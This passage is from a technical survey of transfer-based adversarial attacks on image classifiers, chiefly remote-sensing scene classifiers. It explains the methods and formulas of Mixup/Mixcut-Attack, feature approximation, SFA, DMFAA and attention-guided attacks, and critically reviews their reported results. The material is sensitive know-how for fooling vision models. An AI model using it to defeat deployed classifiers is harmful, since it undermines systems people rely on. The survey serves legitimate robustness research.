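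### Mixup-Attack and Mixcut-Attack step by step

FIA is designed to remove the evidence for the true class. Mixup-Attack instead pulls the image's shallow features towards those of a virtual image that belongs to no particular class. It has five steps.

**1. Build the virtual image.** The attacker takes one random training image from each of ten classes and averages them:

$$\tilde x = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i$$

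Mixcut-Attack divides the virtual image into ten horizontal strips and fills each from a different class. In a 256×256 image, each strip is about 26 pixels high. Xu and Ghamisi chose ten classes empirically, reasoning that more variety makes the virtual image less likely to resemble the input. Some resemblance may remain, since the input's own class may be one of the ten.

These two virtual images look very different. Averaging ten unrelated pictures reduces their contrast to roughly a third, because bright areas in one rarely line up with bright areas in the others. Matching the features of the averaged image may therefore work partly by weakening the scene's own edges. Mixcut's strips keep their full contrast but have nine artificial borders between them.

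**2. Extract the features.** The surrogate processes the image and the virtual image through its first pooling layer. For a 256×256 input, this layer in ResNet18 outputs 64 feature maps of 64×64 values, or 262,144 values in all. This step is less clear for RegNetX-400MF, because the standard RegNetX design has no pooling until just before the classifier. If Xu and Ghamisi used that pooling layer, they attacked deep features in this surrogate.

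**3. Compare the features.** Let $a_i$ be the feature values of the image under attack and $b_i$ those of the virtual image. The feature loss is

$$L_{mix} = -\sum_i a_i \log\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

Without the minus sign, the sum has the form of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Raising $L_{mix}$ lowers the divergence, which should make the features more alike.

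This interpretation requires each set of features to be positive and add up to 1, and raw feature values do not meet these conditions. Unless the features are scaled to meet them, the formula pulls features towards the wrong values. If $b_i$ is 2, for instance, the term $a_i \log(a_i/b_i)$ is smallest when $a_i$ is 0.74, not 2. Many features in these networks are also exactly zero, which can make the ratio undefined. The code presumably scales the features first, although the paper's description of the method omits this step. After scaling, the loss compares only the relative sizes of the features, not their overall magnitude.

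$L_{mix}$ does not use the true label, so Xu and Ghamisi add the cross-entropy loss with a weight β of 0.0005 for Mixup-Attack and 0.005 for Mixcut-Attack. The output loss may still have a substantial influence at these small weights because $L_{mix}$ is a sum over hundreds of thousands of values. Mixcut-Attack's success rate rose as β increased to 0.005 and then levelled off. Mixup-Attack did better with a small β, especially on UCM.

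**5. Update the image.** The attacker adds the gradient of the combined loss to the accumulated momentum, takes a rescaled step of size 1, and repeats steps 2 to 5 until the image has had five updates. The virtual image stays the same throughout.

The next table compares both attacks with I-FGSM on AID. It gives raw success rates averaged over the five victims that never served as surrogates: VGG16, Inception-v3, ResNet101, DenseNet201 and RegNetX-16GF.

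| Surrogate | I-FGSM (%) | Mixup-Attack (%) | Mixcut-Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 46.6 | 71.3 | 74.3 |
| ResNet18 | 65.7 | 82.7 | 86.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 61.5 | 87.7 | 85.8 |
| RegNetX-400MF | 38.2 | 70.4 | 70.9 |

Mixup-Attack improved on I-FGSM by 17 to 32 points, and the weakest surrogate gained the most. The gap between the best and worst surrogates therefore shrank from 28 points to 17. DenseNet121 also overtook ResNet18 in the surrogate ranking.

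Better transfer sometimes came with a lower success rate against the surrogate. With ResNet18 as the surrogate, Mixup-Attack fooled it on 83% of UCM images, while I-FGSM fooled it on all of them. Xu and Ghamisi attribute this to the feature loss, which does not directly push the surrogate towards a wrong label. The lower rate is consistent with the attack overfitting less, although the Mixcut version fooled the surrogate on 97% of images and still transferred well.

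One result is hard to explain with shared shallow features. With AlexNet as the surrogate, Mixup-Attack raised the success rate against DenseNet201 from 36.92% to 61.24%, but against DenseNet121 only from 45.80% to 47.18%. The two networks begin with the same arrangement of layers and differ mainly in depth, so the attack should have helped about equally against both. Xu and Ghamisi report only one training run per network, so the difference may be due to random variation in training.

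### How much the feature loss contributes

Xu and Ghamisi tested the parts of their attacks by adding them one at a time, with ResNet18 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim.

| Attack | Components | UCM (%) | AID (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Output loss only | 31.71 | 56.40 |
| Mixup-Attack | Output and feature losses | 64.57 | 64.54 |
| Mixup-Attack | Both losses and momentum | 70.86 | 77.00 |
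| Mixcut-Attack | Output and feature losses | 43.05 | 61.28 |
| Mixcut-Attack | Both losses and momentum | 64.29 | 76.52 |

The feature loss is the main reason for Mixup-Attack's success on UCM, where it adds 33 points and momentum adds 6. On AID, momentum adds 12 points and the feature loss adds 8. Momentum also contributes more than the feature loss to Mixcut-Attack, with 21 points compared with 11 on UCM and 15 compared with 5 on AID.

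Xu and Ghamisi compared Mixup-Attack only with attacks that lack momentum. Their main results therefore combine the benefit of attacking features with that of momentum, a well-known addition that would probably have helped I-FGSM too. They did not test the output loss with momentum but without the feature loss. If that combination reached 70% on AID, for example, the feature loss would account for only 7 of the 21 points that Mixup-Attack gained.

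The ablation is also limited because it uses only one pair of networks. Xu and Ghamisi chose β using this same pair, which favours the versions with a feature loss. The pair is also not typical. With ResNet18 as the surrogate on AID, Mixup-Attack's total gain over I-FGSM ranges from 4 points against VGG16 to 34 against AlexNet, and the ablation does not show which component causes this variation.

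Mixcut-Attack's reported UCM success rate against Inception-v3 is also inconsistent. The ablation and the main results both give 64.29%, but when Xu and Ghamisi separately tested Inception-v3 on the released images, which they made with the same attack and surrogate, its accuracy was 24.86%, a success rate of 75.14%. The two sets of UCM figures agree exactly for the other eight networks in the main results, so one of the Inception-v3 figures is probably an error. If the ablation's figure is wrong, momentum added 32 points there instead of 21.

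The same paper's experiments on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, provide better evidence for the feature loss. With FCN-8s as the surrogate and SegNet as the victim, the feature loss in Mixup-Attack raised the share of misclassified pixels from 24.57% to 70.20% on aerial images of Vaihingen, a German town. Momentum added only 1.4 points. On satellite images of Zurich, the feature loss raised the rate from 18.11% to 52.16%, and momentum added 0.2 points. Attacking shallow features can greatly improve transfer without momentum, though the size of the benefit depends on the task and the images.

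### The UAE-RS dataset

Xu and Ghamisi released their adversarial images as UAE-RS (universal adversarial examples in remote sensing), which they describe as the field's first dataset of black-box adversarial examples. For scene classification, it contains perturbed versions of the 1,050 UCM and 5,000 AID test images, all made with Mixcut-Attack on ResNet18. It also has ten large images for segmentation, made with Mixup-Attack on FCN-8s.

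A researcher can run a classifier on the clean and perturbed images and report the fall in accuracy, without training a surrogate or implementing an attack. None of the 15 networks other than the surrogate scored above 41% on the perturbed UCM images or above 24% on the perturbed AID images.

These comparisons are fair only if the classifier was not trained on the clean versions of the test images. A network that has learned the labels of those images may seem more robust than it is. Researchers who use UAE-RS should therefore keep Xu and Ghamisi's training and test split instead of drawing a new one at random.

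A high score on UAE-RS is also limited evidence of robustness, because the fixed images come from one attack on one surrogate. Perturbations made on DenseNet121 or AlexNet may be harder for a particular classifier to resist, and a classifier trained to recognise Mixcut's perturbations could score well but still be vulnerable to others. The dataset is most useful for a quick comparison under identical conditions, followed by tests with new attacks.

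### Changing the image whose features the attack imitates

Mixup-Attack represents "no class" with a virtual image made from ten classes, either as an average or as a set of strips. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried other virtual images in *Generating Adversarial Examples Against Remote Sensing Scene Classification via Feature Approximation*. Their feature approximation (FA) attack moves the features of a clean image towards those of a virtual image that should not belong to any category. For the virtual image, they tested featureless images and images produced by data augmentation, the random alterations used to add variety to training data.

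Mixup-Attack may succeed because it removes the patterns of the true class or because it introduces patterns from other classes. An attack that imitates a blank image can mainly remove patterns. If attacks using the two kinds of virtual image transferred equally well from the same surrogate with the same budget, the patterns of the ten classes would probably not be essential to Mixup-Attack's success.

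Multimodel feature approximation (MFA) extends the attack to several surrogate models. Zhu and colleagues report that it beat advanced untargeted black-box attacks by more than 15% on average on UCM and AID. This gain is hard to attribute to the feature loss alone, because using several surrogates can greatly improve even an ordinary attack, as Liu and Chen's group showed on everyday photographs in 2016. Isolating the effect of the feature loss would require giving the rival attacks the same surrogates, then removing the feature loss from MFA.

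FA also has a targeted version, which imitates an image from the chosen wrong class. Zhu and colleagues report that it outperformed several targeted attacks in white-box tests. It may transfer less well than the untargeted version, as targeted attacks usually do.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues object that Mixup-Attack and FA do not specifically weaken the features of the true class and ignore that some feature channels matter more than others. Both attacks give the same weight to a change in a feature that distinguishes runways from freeways as to an equally large change in a feature that does not help distinguish any classes.

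Their own attack, for hyperspectral images with many wavelength bands, is designed to move the adversarial features away from the original ones. It first multiplies the original features by a fixed factor and weights each channel based on its variance. The multiplication gives the attack an initial direction. For example, if the loss is the squared difference between the original and adversarial values of a feature, and both start at 3, the gradient is zero. Doubling the original value to 6 creates a difference of 3, which the attack can increase by lowering the adversarial value below 3. The attack therefore suppresses active features from the first step.

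### A targeted version for radar images

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Shallow-Feature Attack on SAR Images* (Lin, Pan et al., 2023) combines Mixup-Attack's KL loss with FIA's averaged gradients. Its shallow-feature attack (SFA) tries to make a radar classifier label any military vehicle as a BTR-60, an armoured transport. The images come from MSTAR, a radar dataset with ten vehicle types, so the task is recognising a single object, not classifying a scene.

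At each step, SFA makes 30 copies of the image, masks 30% of the pixels in each, and averages the gradients at the surrogate's first pooling layer. It multiplies the averaged gradient by the feature map to get what Lin and colleagues call "critical features". It does the same for a real image of a BTR-60, scales both sets of features into approximate probability distributions, and compares them using the KL divergence. A second loss moves the surrogate's output away from the true class and towards BTR-60.

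Lin and colleagues tested SFA with four surrogates and eight victims, using a perturbation budget of 1. Averaged over the single-step, iterative and momentum versions, SFA's success rate was 3.73 points higher than that of the corresponding FGSM attacks, but only 1.71 points higher than that of SVA, an earlier attack on radar images. When they combined the four surrogates, SFA's margin was 4.61 points over the FGSM attacks and 1.26 points over SVA.

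The absolute success rates were low. From AlexNet to ResNet50, the momentum version of SFA produced the BTR-60 label on 11.12% of images, compared with 5.12% for the momentum version of FGSM. Targeted transfer is much harder than untargeted transfer, even with a feature loss designed for it, and the small perturbation budget may also have contributed.

SFA also requires more computation than the attacks it is compared with. Because it recalculates the critical features at each step, a five-step attack needs gradients for at least 150 masked copies, whereas iterative FGSM needs five gradients. Lin and colleagues do not give the FGSM attacks a similar number of gradients, so the improvement could come partly from averaging.

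Lin and colleagues found that too much emphasis on shallow features can weaken the attack. SFA gives the feature loss a weight of *w* and the output loss a weight of 1 − *w*, so *w* = 0 is FGSM and *w* = 0.5 weights the losses equally. Equal weights still beat FGSM by 1.64 points against DenseNet201, but against Inception-v3, SFA beat FGSM only when *w* was between 0.1 and 0.3. Lin and colleagues suggest that a heavily weighted feature loss pulls the perturbation away from the decision boundary, and they recommend *w* = 0.2. Mixcut-Attack also needed a sufficiently strong output loss.

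The attack succeeded most often when the mask removed 30% or 40% of the pixels and least often when it removed 50%, the largest share tested. Masking half the image probably destroys the structure that the attack is meant to identify.

### DMFAA: distilling a surrogate from Mamba

The feature attacks above use existing networks as surrogates. Peng and colleagues first train a special surrogate, then run a feature attack on it. They call the combination the Distillation-based Model with Feature-based Adversarial Attack (DMFAA).

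**Training the surrogate.** In distillation, a student network learns from the predictions of a teacher as well as from the true labels. For example, a teacher might give an image 70% for medium residential and 25% for dense residential, which tells the student more than the single correct label does. DMFAA's student *S* is a ResNet-50, and it has two teachers: Mamba-l, the larger of two Mamba networks in the study, and another ResNet-50. The training loss is

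$$L_S = 0.5\,\mathrm{KL}(S, T_{Mamba}) + 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}(S, T_{ResNet}) + \mathrm{CE}(S)$$

where the KL terms compare the student's predicted class probabilities with each teacher's, and CE is the cross-entropy with the true labels.

Peng and colleagues give two reasons for choosing Mamba. It processes the image more globally than a CNN, so the student may learn to use a wider range of features. Mamba also resisted multi-step white-box attacks better than the CNNs they tested, and they expect attacks on a more robust surrogate to produce stronger perturbations. Awad and colleagues' results with adversarially trained surrogates support the second idea. But Peng and colleagues do not measure how robust the student became. Their training loss also matches only the teachers' outputs, so any change in the student's shallow features is indirect.

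**Aggregating the gradients.** DMFAA calculates feature importance from two sets of altered images:

- The first set masks 5% of the pixels and splits the result into coarse and fine detail with a wavelet transform. It then multiplies each coarse value by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1 and reassembles the image. Peng and colleagues intend the gradients from these images to capture "semantic" features, meaning the contours and textures that different networks have in common.
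- The second set consists of adversarial images made by a white-box attack on the surrogate. The gradients from these images are supposed to capture "non-semantic" features, which people don't notice but networks may use.

For each set *m*, the attack multiplies the features of the clean image by the loss gradients and adds up the results:

$$G_m = \sum_n f_k(x) \odot \frac{\partial J}{\partial f_k}\Big|_{x_n^{(m)}}$$

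It then scales $G_1$ and $G_2$ to the same length and combines them into one set of weights *G*. If the features cannot be negative, as is usual after a CNN's activation function, a feature with the value 0 in the clean image gets a weight of 0. The feature loss can therefore amplify or suppress patterns already in the scene but gives no reward for creating new ones.

**Perturbing the image.** The final loss is

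$$L_{total} = L_{CE}\big(T(x_{adv}), y\big) + 3\sum_i G_i\, f_{k,i}(x_{adv})$$

where *T* randomly rotates, flips or crops the image before the surrogate classifies it. This suits overhead images because a harbour seen from above is still a harbour when rotated. The attack maximises the loss with momentum, taking 30 sign steps of size 1 under a stated budget of 16.

The table compares DMFAA with BFA, the best of the earlier feature attacks in the study, by type of victim model. The CNN column covers the same five victims as before. The transformers are ViT, Swin and MaxViT, and the CLIP column averages the results for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

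| Dataset | Attack | CNNs (%) | Transformers (%) | CLIP (%) | Mamba (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AID | BFA | 91.8 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 54.7 |
| AID | DMFAA | 93.7 | 82.6 | 85.0 | 68.7 |
| UCM | BFA | 85.8 | 48.3 | 75.2 | 23.6 |
| UCM | DMFAA | 82.8 | 64.3 | 86.2 | 56.2 |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | BFA | 87.9 | 74.7 | 80.7 | 39.3 |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | DMFAA | 93.5 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 78.8 |

DMFAA's lead is largest against the two Mamba victims, but one of them, Mamba-l, is also the surrogate's teacher. If Peng and colleagues used the same trained copy in both roles, the surrogate was trained on that victim's own predictions, which a transfer attack is not supposed to use. Mamba-b is a better test, though it is closely related to the teacher. DMFAA led BFA against it by 15 points on AID, 35 on UCM and 36 on NWPU-RESISC45.

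All the rival attacks used an undistilled ResNet-50. Peng and colleagues measured the effect of distillation by running a momentum attack on surrogates with different first teachers. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of 300 AID images.

| First teacher | CNNs (%) | Transformers (%) | CLIP (%) | Mamba (%) | All 13 victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 20.3 | 53.8 |
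| ViT | 60.4 | 61.7 | 58.8 | 23.5 | 54.5 |
| ResNet18 | 67.8 | 64.2 | 58.5 | 24.2 | 58.6 |
| Mamba-l | 71.1 | 64.2 | 61.8 | 31.8 | 61.7 |

Distillation from Mamba raised the average by about 8 points, with gains of 6 against transformers, 5 against CLIP and 11 against Mamba. On AID, DMFAA leads BFA by 6, 5 and 14 points in these groups. The gains from two changes may not add up, but the better surrogate could account for most of DMFAA's advantage outside CNNs on this dataset.

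Using ResNet18, an ordinary CNN, as the first teacher still produced more than half of the 8-point gain. Against transformers, the two teachers did equally well. Much of the benefit may therefore come from distillation itself rather than from knowledge specific to Mamba, perhaps because learning from a teacher's probabilities produces a smoother model. Distillation from a vision transformer barely helped, which suggests that not every teacher with a different architecture improves transfer.

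The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain, because the momentum attack without distillation averages 53.8% in this experiment and 57.3% in the main AID results. The difference is greatest for the ResNet-50 victim, at 73% here and 92% in the main results, so Peng and colleagues may have used a different copy of the surrogate. Distillation adds only about 4.5 points over the 57.3% average.

Peng and colleagues conclude that the distilled surrogate performs poorly against CNNs on AID and UCM. The performance is poor only in relative terms, since DMFAA's success rates against the five CNNs are 89% to 97% on AID and 78% to 89% on UCM. Their ablation also complicates the explanation, because distillation raised the momentum attack's success rate against CNNs on AID by 11 points, more than it did against transformers. If the same is true of UCM, DMFAA's lower results there must come from its feature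 attack or from an interaction between the two stages. Running BFA and SFCoT on the distilled surrogate would settle the question.

The evidence for the two kinds of aggregated gradient is less detailed. In a test on UCM with ResNet152 as the surrogate, altering the coarse part of the image gave an average success rate of 52.0%, compared with 49.7% for altering the whole image and about 47% for altering only fine detail. Peng and colleagues also report that each gradient improved transfer and that the full combination worked best. The full combination includes the random rotations, flips and crops, so its advantage can't be credited to the feature losses alone.

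Peng and colleagues chose the distillation weights and the number of steps by comparing success rates on victim models that also appear in the main results. Tuning on these models could favour DMFAA more than Mixup-Attack, because DMFAA has many more settings. DMFAA also takes more time and computing power than the competing attacks, because the attacker has to train the surrogate by distillation before making the first adversarial image.

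## Attacks guided by attention maps

Unlike feature-level attacks, which choose internal features to disturb, attention-guided attacks start from a map of the image regions that contribute most to the surrogate model's decision. The attacker either tries to change that map or concentrates the perturbation on the regions it highlights. Researchers developed these attacks on everyday photographs, which usually show one main object, but many satellite scenes have no main object.

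### Three meanings of "attention"

The attacks in this section mostly use attention maps, which a researcher computes after a network has classified an image. These maps are not part of the network and do not affect its output.

An attention module, by contrast, is a small group of layers inside a CNN that learns to give some feature channels or image regions more weight than others. EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV3, two of the victim models in earlier experiments, contain modules that weight channels. Self-attention, the main operation of a transformer, computes how strongly each patch of the image draws on every other patch.

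Papers on transfer attacks use the word "attention" even more loosely. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022), which introduced NAA, calls FIA's averaged gradients "the attention", although they weight neurons rather than image regions.

### How Grad-CAM computes a map

Class activation mapping (CAM) works for CNNs that average their last convolutional features over the whole image and pass the averages to one linear layer. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of channel *k* in cell (*i*, *j*), *Z* the number of cells, and $w^c_k$ the weight of channel *k* for class *c*. Apart from any constant added by the last layer, the class score is

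$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The sum in brackets is one cell's contribution, and CAM displays it for every cell. The average of the map is therefore the class score.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the method to other CNNs by taking the weights from gradients:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

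Here $y^c$ is the score for class *c* before the network converts its scores to probabilities. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map shows only the regions that support the class.

Suppose a network's last layer has two channels and four cells. The gradients of the airport score average 0.5 over channel 1 and −0.25 over channel 2. The gradients of the forest score average −0.25 over channel 1 and 0.5 over channel 2.

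| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 (runway edges) | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2 (tree texture) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Weighted sum for airport | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM for airport | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum for forest | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM for forest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If CAM also applies to this network, each class score is proportional to the average of that class's weighted sums, which is 1 for airport and 0.25 for forest, so the network predicts "airport". The two maps highlight opposite corners of the same image because a map depends on the chosen class as well as the pixels.

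Grad-CAM maps are coarse. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 14×14 cells, so each cell spans about 5.5 m on the ground in a UCM image but about 350 m in the widest AID images.

CAM and Grad-CAM also require access to the network's internals. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate a map from a network's outputs alone, but this takes many queries, which a transfer attack does not allow. The attacker can therefore compute a map only for the surrogate and must assume that the victim's map is similar.

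### The premise and its first use: a loss on the map

*Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (2022) describes the assumption behind these attacks as the idea that different networks classify an image using similar features. If the networks also find those features in the same regions, an attack that changes the surrogate's map should change the victim's too. One way to use this idea is to add the map to the loss:

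$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; J(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\, D\big(H(x+\delta),\, H(x)\big)$$

*H* is the surrogate's attention map, *D* measures how different two maps are, and λ sets the weight of that difference.

Wu, Su and colleagues (2020) introduced the attention-guided transfer attack (ATA) in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention*. ATA computes its attention map from gradients with respect to the surrogate's internal features, so it is closely related to feature-level attacks. It prioritizes corrupting features that many architectures are likely to use. They report that ATA outperformed earlier attacks on ImageNet classifiers in both white-box and black-box tests.

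In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, Chen, He and colleagues (2020) compared several ways of attacking a network's attention map. Their evidence that different networks have similar attention maps is a figure showing the maps of VGG19, Inception-v3 and DenseNet121 for three photographs. They computed the maps with SGLRP, a method that passes a class's score back through the network and divides it among the values that produced it.

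Let $h_c(x)$ be the map for class *c*. Their "distract" loss scales the true class's map by its largest value and pushes it away from the original:

$$L_{dstc} = -\left\lVert \frac{h_y(x_{adv})}{\max h_y(x_{adv})} - \frac{h_y(x)}{\max h_y(x)} \right\rVert_1$$

Their "log boundary" loss compares the total size of the true class's map with that of the class *j* that has the second-highest probability:

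$$L_{log} = \log\lVert h_y(x_{adv})\rVert_1 - \log\lVert h_j(x_{adv})\rVert_1$$

The attacker minimises either loss. The final attack, called Attack on Attention (AoA), combines the log boundary loss with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

Chen, He and colleagues attacked ResNet50 and measured conditional success rates on seven other networks, using five random samples of 200 ImageNet photographs. Every attack stopped once the root-mean-square change exceeded 7 grey levels, and no single value could change by more than 25.5. The table shows the published rates averaged over the seven networks.

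| Loss | What the attack does | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (PGD) | Lowers the probability of the true class | 44.1 |
| Suppress | Shrinks the true class's map | 48.3 |
| Distract | Moves the true class's map | 48.2 |
| Boundary | Lowers the difference between the two classes' map totals | 37.8 |
| Log boundary | Lowers the ratio between the two classes' map totals | 54.1 |
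| AoA | Log boundary plus cross-entropy | 57.4 |

AoA improved on PGD by 13 points, but little of that gain can be credited to moving the attention map. Distract, the only one of these losses that concerns just the map's location, gained only 4 points. Its effect ranged from a drop of 0.7 points against DenseNet121 to a gain of 8.7 against ResNet152.

The boundary and log boundary losses compare the same two quantities, but their results differ by 16 points, so the scaling of the loss matters more here than which regions the map highlights. Comparing map totals may also be close to comparing class scores, since in CAM the average of the map is the class score. This equality does not hold exactly for SGLRP, but AoA may still work partly by attacking the output with an unusually scaled loss.

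The choice of surrogate affected the rates more than the attention loss did. The table below shows the average rates over the six victims that both surrogates share.

| Surrogate | PGD (%) | AoA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 42.5 | 55.6 |
| VGG19 | 70.3 | 78.9 |

PGD on VGG19 transferred better than AoA on ResNet50. Chen, He and colleagues suggest that VGG19's clearer attention maps might explain why it is a good surrogate, but they did not test this.

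DAmageNet is a set of 50,000 perturbed ImageNet images made with VGG19. The perturbations combine AoA with an input transformation that averages gradients over copies of the image at different brightness levels. Their raw success rate was above 85% on all 13 ordinary networks tested.

### The second use: a mask on the perturbation

An attacker can also leave the loss unchanged and use the attention map to decide where to perturb the image. In *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2020) changed only the salient regions of photographs, applying the same change to every pixel in a superpixel (a small patch of similar pixels). They found that perturbing the background was less useful than perturbing the salient object, and that their attack survived image-processing defences better than existing attacks.

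Whether a mask helps depends on how one measures the size of the perturbation. Suppose the salient region covers a fraction *p* of the image and accounts for a share *s* of the loss that a full-image sign attack would add to the victim. At the same ε, the masked attack keeps only *s* of the effect. But it also has a smaller root-mean-square change, because most pixels stay the same. If the attacker raises ε inside the mask until both attacks have the same root-mean-square change, the masked attack has

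$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{p}}$$

times the effect of the full attack, as long as the loss still changes in a straight line.

For example, suppose an aircraft and its surroundings cover a quarter of the image and account for 60% of the attack's effect. The masked attack is then 40% weaker than the full-image attack at the same ε, but 20% stronger at the same root-mean-square change. In a forest image, a quarter of the area might account for about a quarter of the effect. The masked attack is then about 75% weaker at the same ε and about 50% weaker at the same root-mean-square change. Masks therefore suit scenes whose evidence is concentrated in a small area.

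### A saliency-guided universal perturbation for satellite images

In *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022) applied a softer mask to overhead images. Their two-stage attack produces one perturbation for all images.

In the first stage, an encoder–decoder network, which compresses its input and then expands it to full size, turns random noise into a perturbation. The attacker adds the perturbation to the training images, runs the results through the surrogate, and adjusts the encoder–decoder to make the surrogate misclassify more of them. During this stage, no pixel value may change by more than 10.

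In the second stage, the attacker computes a Grad-CAM map for each training image, marks every position in it as salient or not, and counts how many maps mark each position as salient. The attacker then multiplies the perturbation by a number above 1 where the count reaches a threshold, and by a number below 1 elsewhere. Enlarging a value already at the limit of 10 would push it over the limit, and Wang, Yin and colleagues do not describe a second clipping step.

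The attack was tested on PatternNet, a dataset of 256×256 images in 38 classes, and not on UCM, AID or NWPU-RESISC45. The training set had 50 images per class, and the validation set had 9,158 images in total. The table gives raw success rates in percent.

| Surrogate | Victim: VGG16 | Victim: VGG19 | Victim: ResNet34 | Victim: ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 95.75 (white-box) | 92.78 | 85.93 | 86.76 |
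| VGG19 | 93.46 | 94.74 (white-box) | 88.03 | 84.23 |
| ResNet34 | 76.10 | 72.30 | 96.26 (white-box) | 86.31 |
| ResNet101 | 84.22 | 81.67 | 91.13 | 97.09 (white-box) |

The 97.09% success rate in the paper's abstract is a white-box result for a perturbation made and tested on ResNet101. The transfer rates range from 72.30% to 93.46%, which is still high for a single perturbation applied to every image.

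The attention map barely changed those transfer rates, which average 85.2% with the map and 85.5% without it. No pair of networks changed by more than 0.8 points. The map did reduce the L2 norm of the perturbation, by 16% for VGG16, 19% for VGG19 and 7% for ResNet101. The result for ResNet34 is unclear because the paper gives two different values for the modified perturbation, one 4% smaller than the original and the other 5% larger.

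The smaller size does not by itself show that the map highlights the right regions, because multiplying the whole perturbation by 0.84 would also shrink it by 16% and might leave transfer nearly unchanged. Wang, Yin and colleagues compared their attack with earlier methods at equal perturbation sizes, but did not compare the map with uniform shrinking.

There is also reason to doubt that this attack works by drawing attention away from objects. Under attack, VGG19 assigned more than 88% of the validation images to just three of the 38 classes. A perturbation that only hid the airplanes and storage tanks would probably cause more varied errors. The concentration suggests that the perturbation adds a strong pattern of its own, which the network recognises whatever the scene contains. Bai and colleagues' universal perturbations, which activate chosen neurons, work in a similar way.

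*STEAM* (Luo, Li et al., 2025) combines an attention mechanism with style transfer to attack scene classifiers. Style transfer gives an image the colours and textures of another while keeping its layout. This suits overhead images, in which season and lighting also change colour and texture. Style transfer generally alters pixels by more than a small ε allows, so a fair comparison with ordinary attacks would also need LPIPS scores.

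### Do networks rely on the same regions of a scene?

The premise that different CNNs rely on the same image regions is most plausible for scenes with one distinctive object. In an image labelled "airplane" or "storage tank", most of the background could belong to many other classes, so accurate networks are likely to rely on the same few regions.

Almost any part of a forest or farmland image is enough to identify the scene. Two networks might both classify it correctly, one relying most on the top left and the other on the bottom right. An attack that moves the surrogate's attention map from one patch of trees to another leaves the evidence for the forest class intact. Chen, He and colleagues intended the distract loss to move attention to irrelevant regions, but a forest image may not contain any.

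Attention maps can also differ between architectures, as Peng and colleagues, who introduced DMFAA, show with a few examples. CNNs may still share maps with each other, but so few examples cannot establish how often they do.

Researchers could test the premise that networks rely on similar image regions by checking whether attacks transfer better between networks whose attention maps of the same images correlate more strongly. Maps of unrelated images may also correlate if networks tend to rely on the centre, so the comparison needs a baseline correlation between maps of different images of the same class. If the premise holds, attention guidance should also improve transfer more for airplanes and storage tanks than for forest and farmland.

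A test that relies on attention maps also has their weaknesses. On 2,510 photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with a direct measure of importance, the change in the network's score when they covered each patch of the image. The rank correlation was only 0.254, although higher than for CAM. Covering patches of the satellite images would therefore be a useful second measure of importance.

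### Does a shifted map cause the error?

Papers often show heat maps from before and after an attack as evidence of how the attack works. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023), for example, shows maps in which attention falls on trivial parts of the face, and concludes that this could explain why its attack transfers well. But a change in the predicted label can itself shift the map, so the shift alone doesn't show that moving attention caused the misclassification.

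In the earlier airport example, a perturbation could cut the runway-edge channel to a quarter of its strength, from (8, 4, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 0, 0), without changing the tree channel or any of the weights. The average for airport would then fall from 1 to −0.13 and the average for forest would rise from 0.25 to 0.81, so the network would classify the image as forest.

The map for airport is now (1, 0, 0, 0), which still peaks in the top left. The map for forest is (0, 0.75, 1, 2), which peaks in the bottom right. In a figure showing the map of the predicted class, the peak would therefore move from one corner to the other, even though the attack only weakened the runway features without moving them. The figure would look almost unchanged if it showed the airport map both times, with each map scaled to its own maximum as is usual.

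Selvaraju and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still marked the correct animals. An attack can thus make a network confidently misclassify an image without moving the true class's map, at least in a white-box setting.

An experimenter could test whether moving the attention map improves transfer by running two attacks on the same surrogate. Both would use perturbations of the same size and lower the true class's score by the same amount, but one would also move the true class's map while the other kept it in place. If moving the map helps, the first attack should fool more victim models.

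A similar control would work for masks. The experimenter could confine one perturbation to the image's own salient region and another to a region of the same shape taken from a different image's map. If both transferred equally well, the benefit would come from concentrating the perturbation rather than from the attention map.

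## Attacks that transform the input or imitate fog and cloud

Two kinds of attack can improve transfer without choosing features or regions inside the surrogate. Input-transformation attacks keep the ordinary loss on the class scores but compute its gradient on randomly altered copies of the image. Weather attacks constrain the perturbation to resemble the fog or cloud in many real overhead images.

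### Averaging gradients over altered copies

At each step, the attacker draws *M* random transformations and replaces the single gradient with an average:

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \nabla_x\, J\big(\theta,\, T_m(x^t_{adv}),\, y\big)$$

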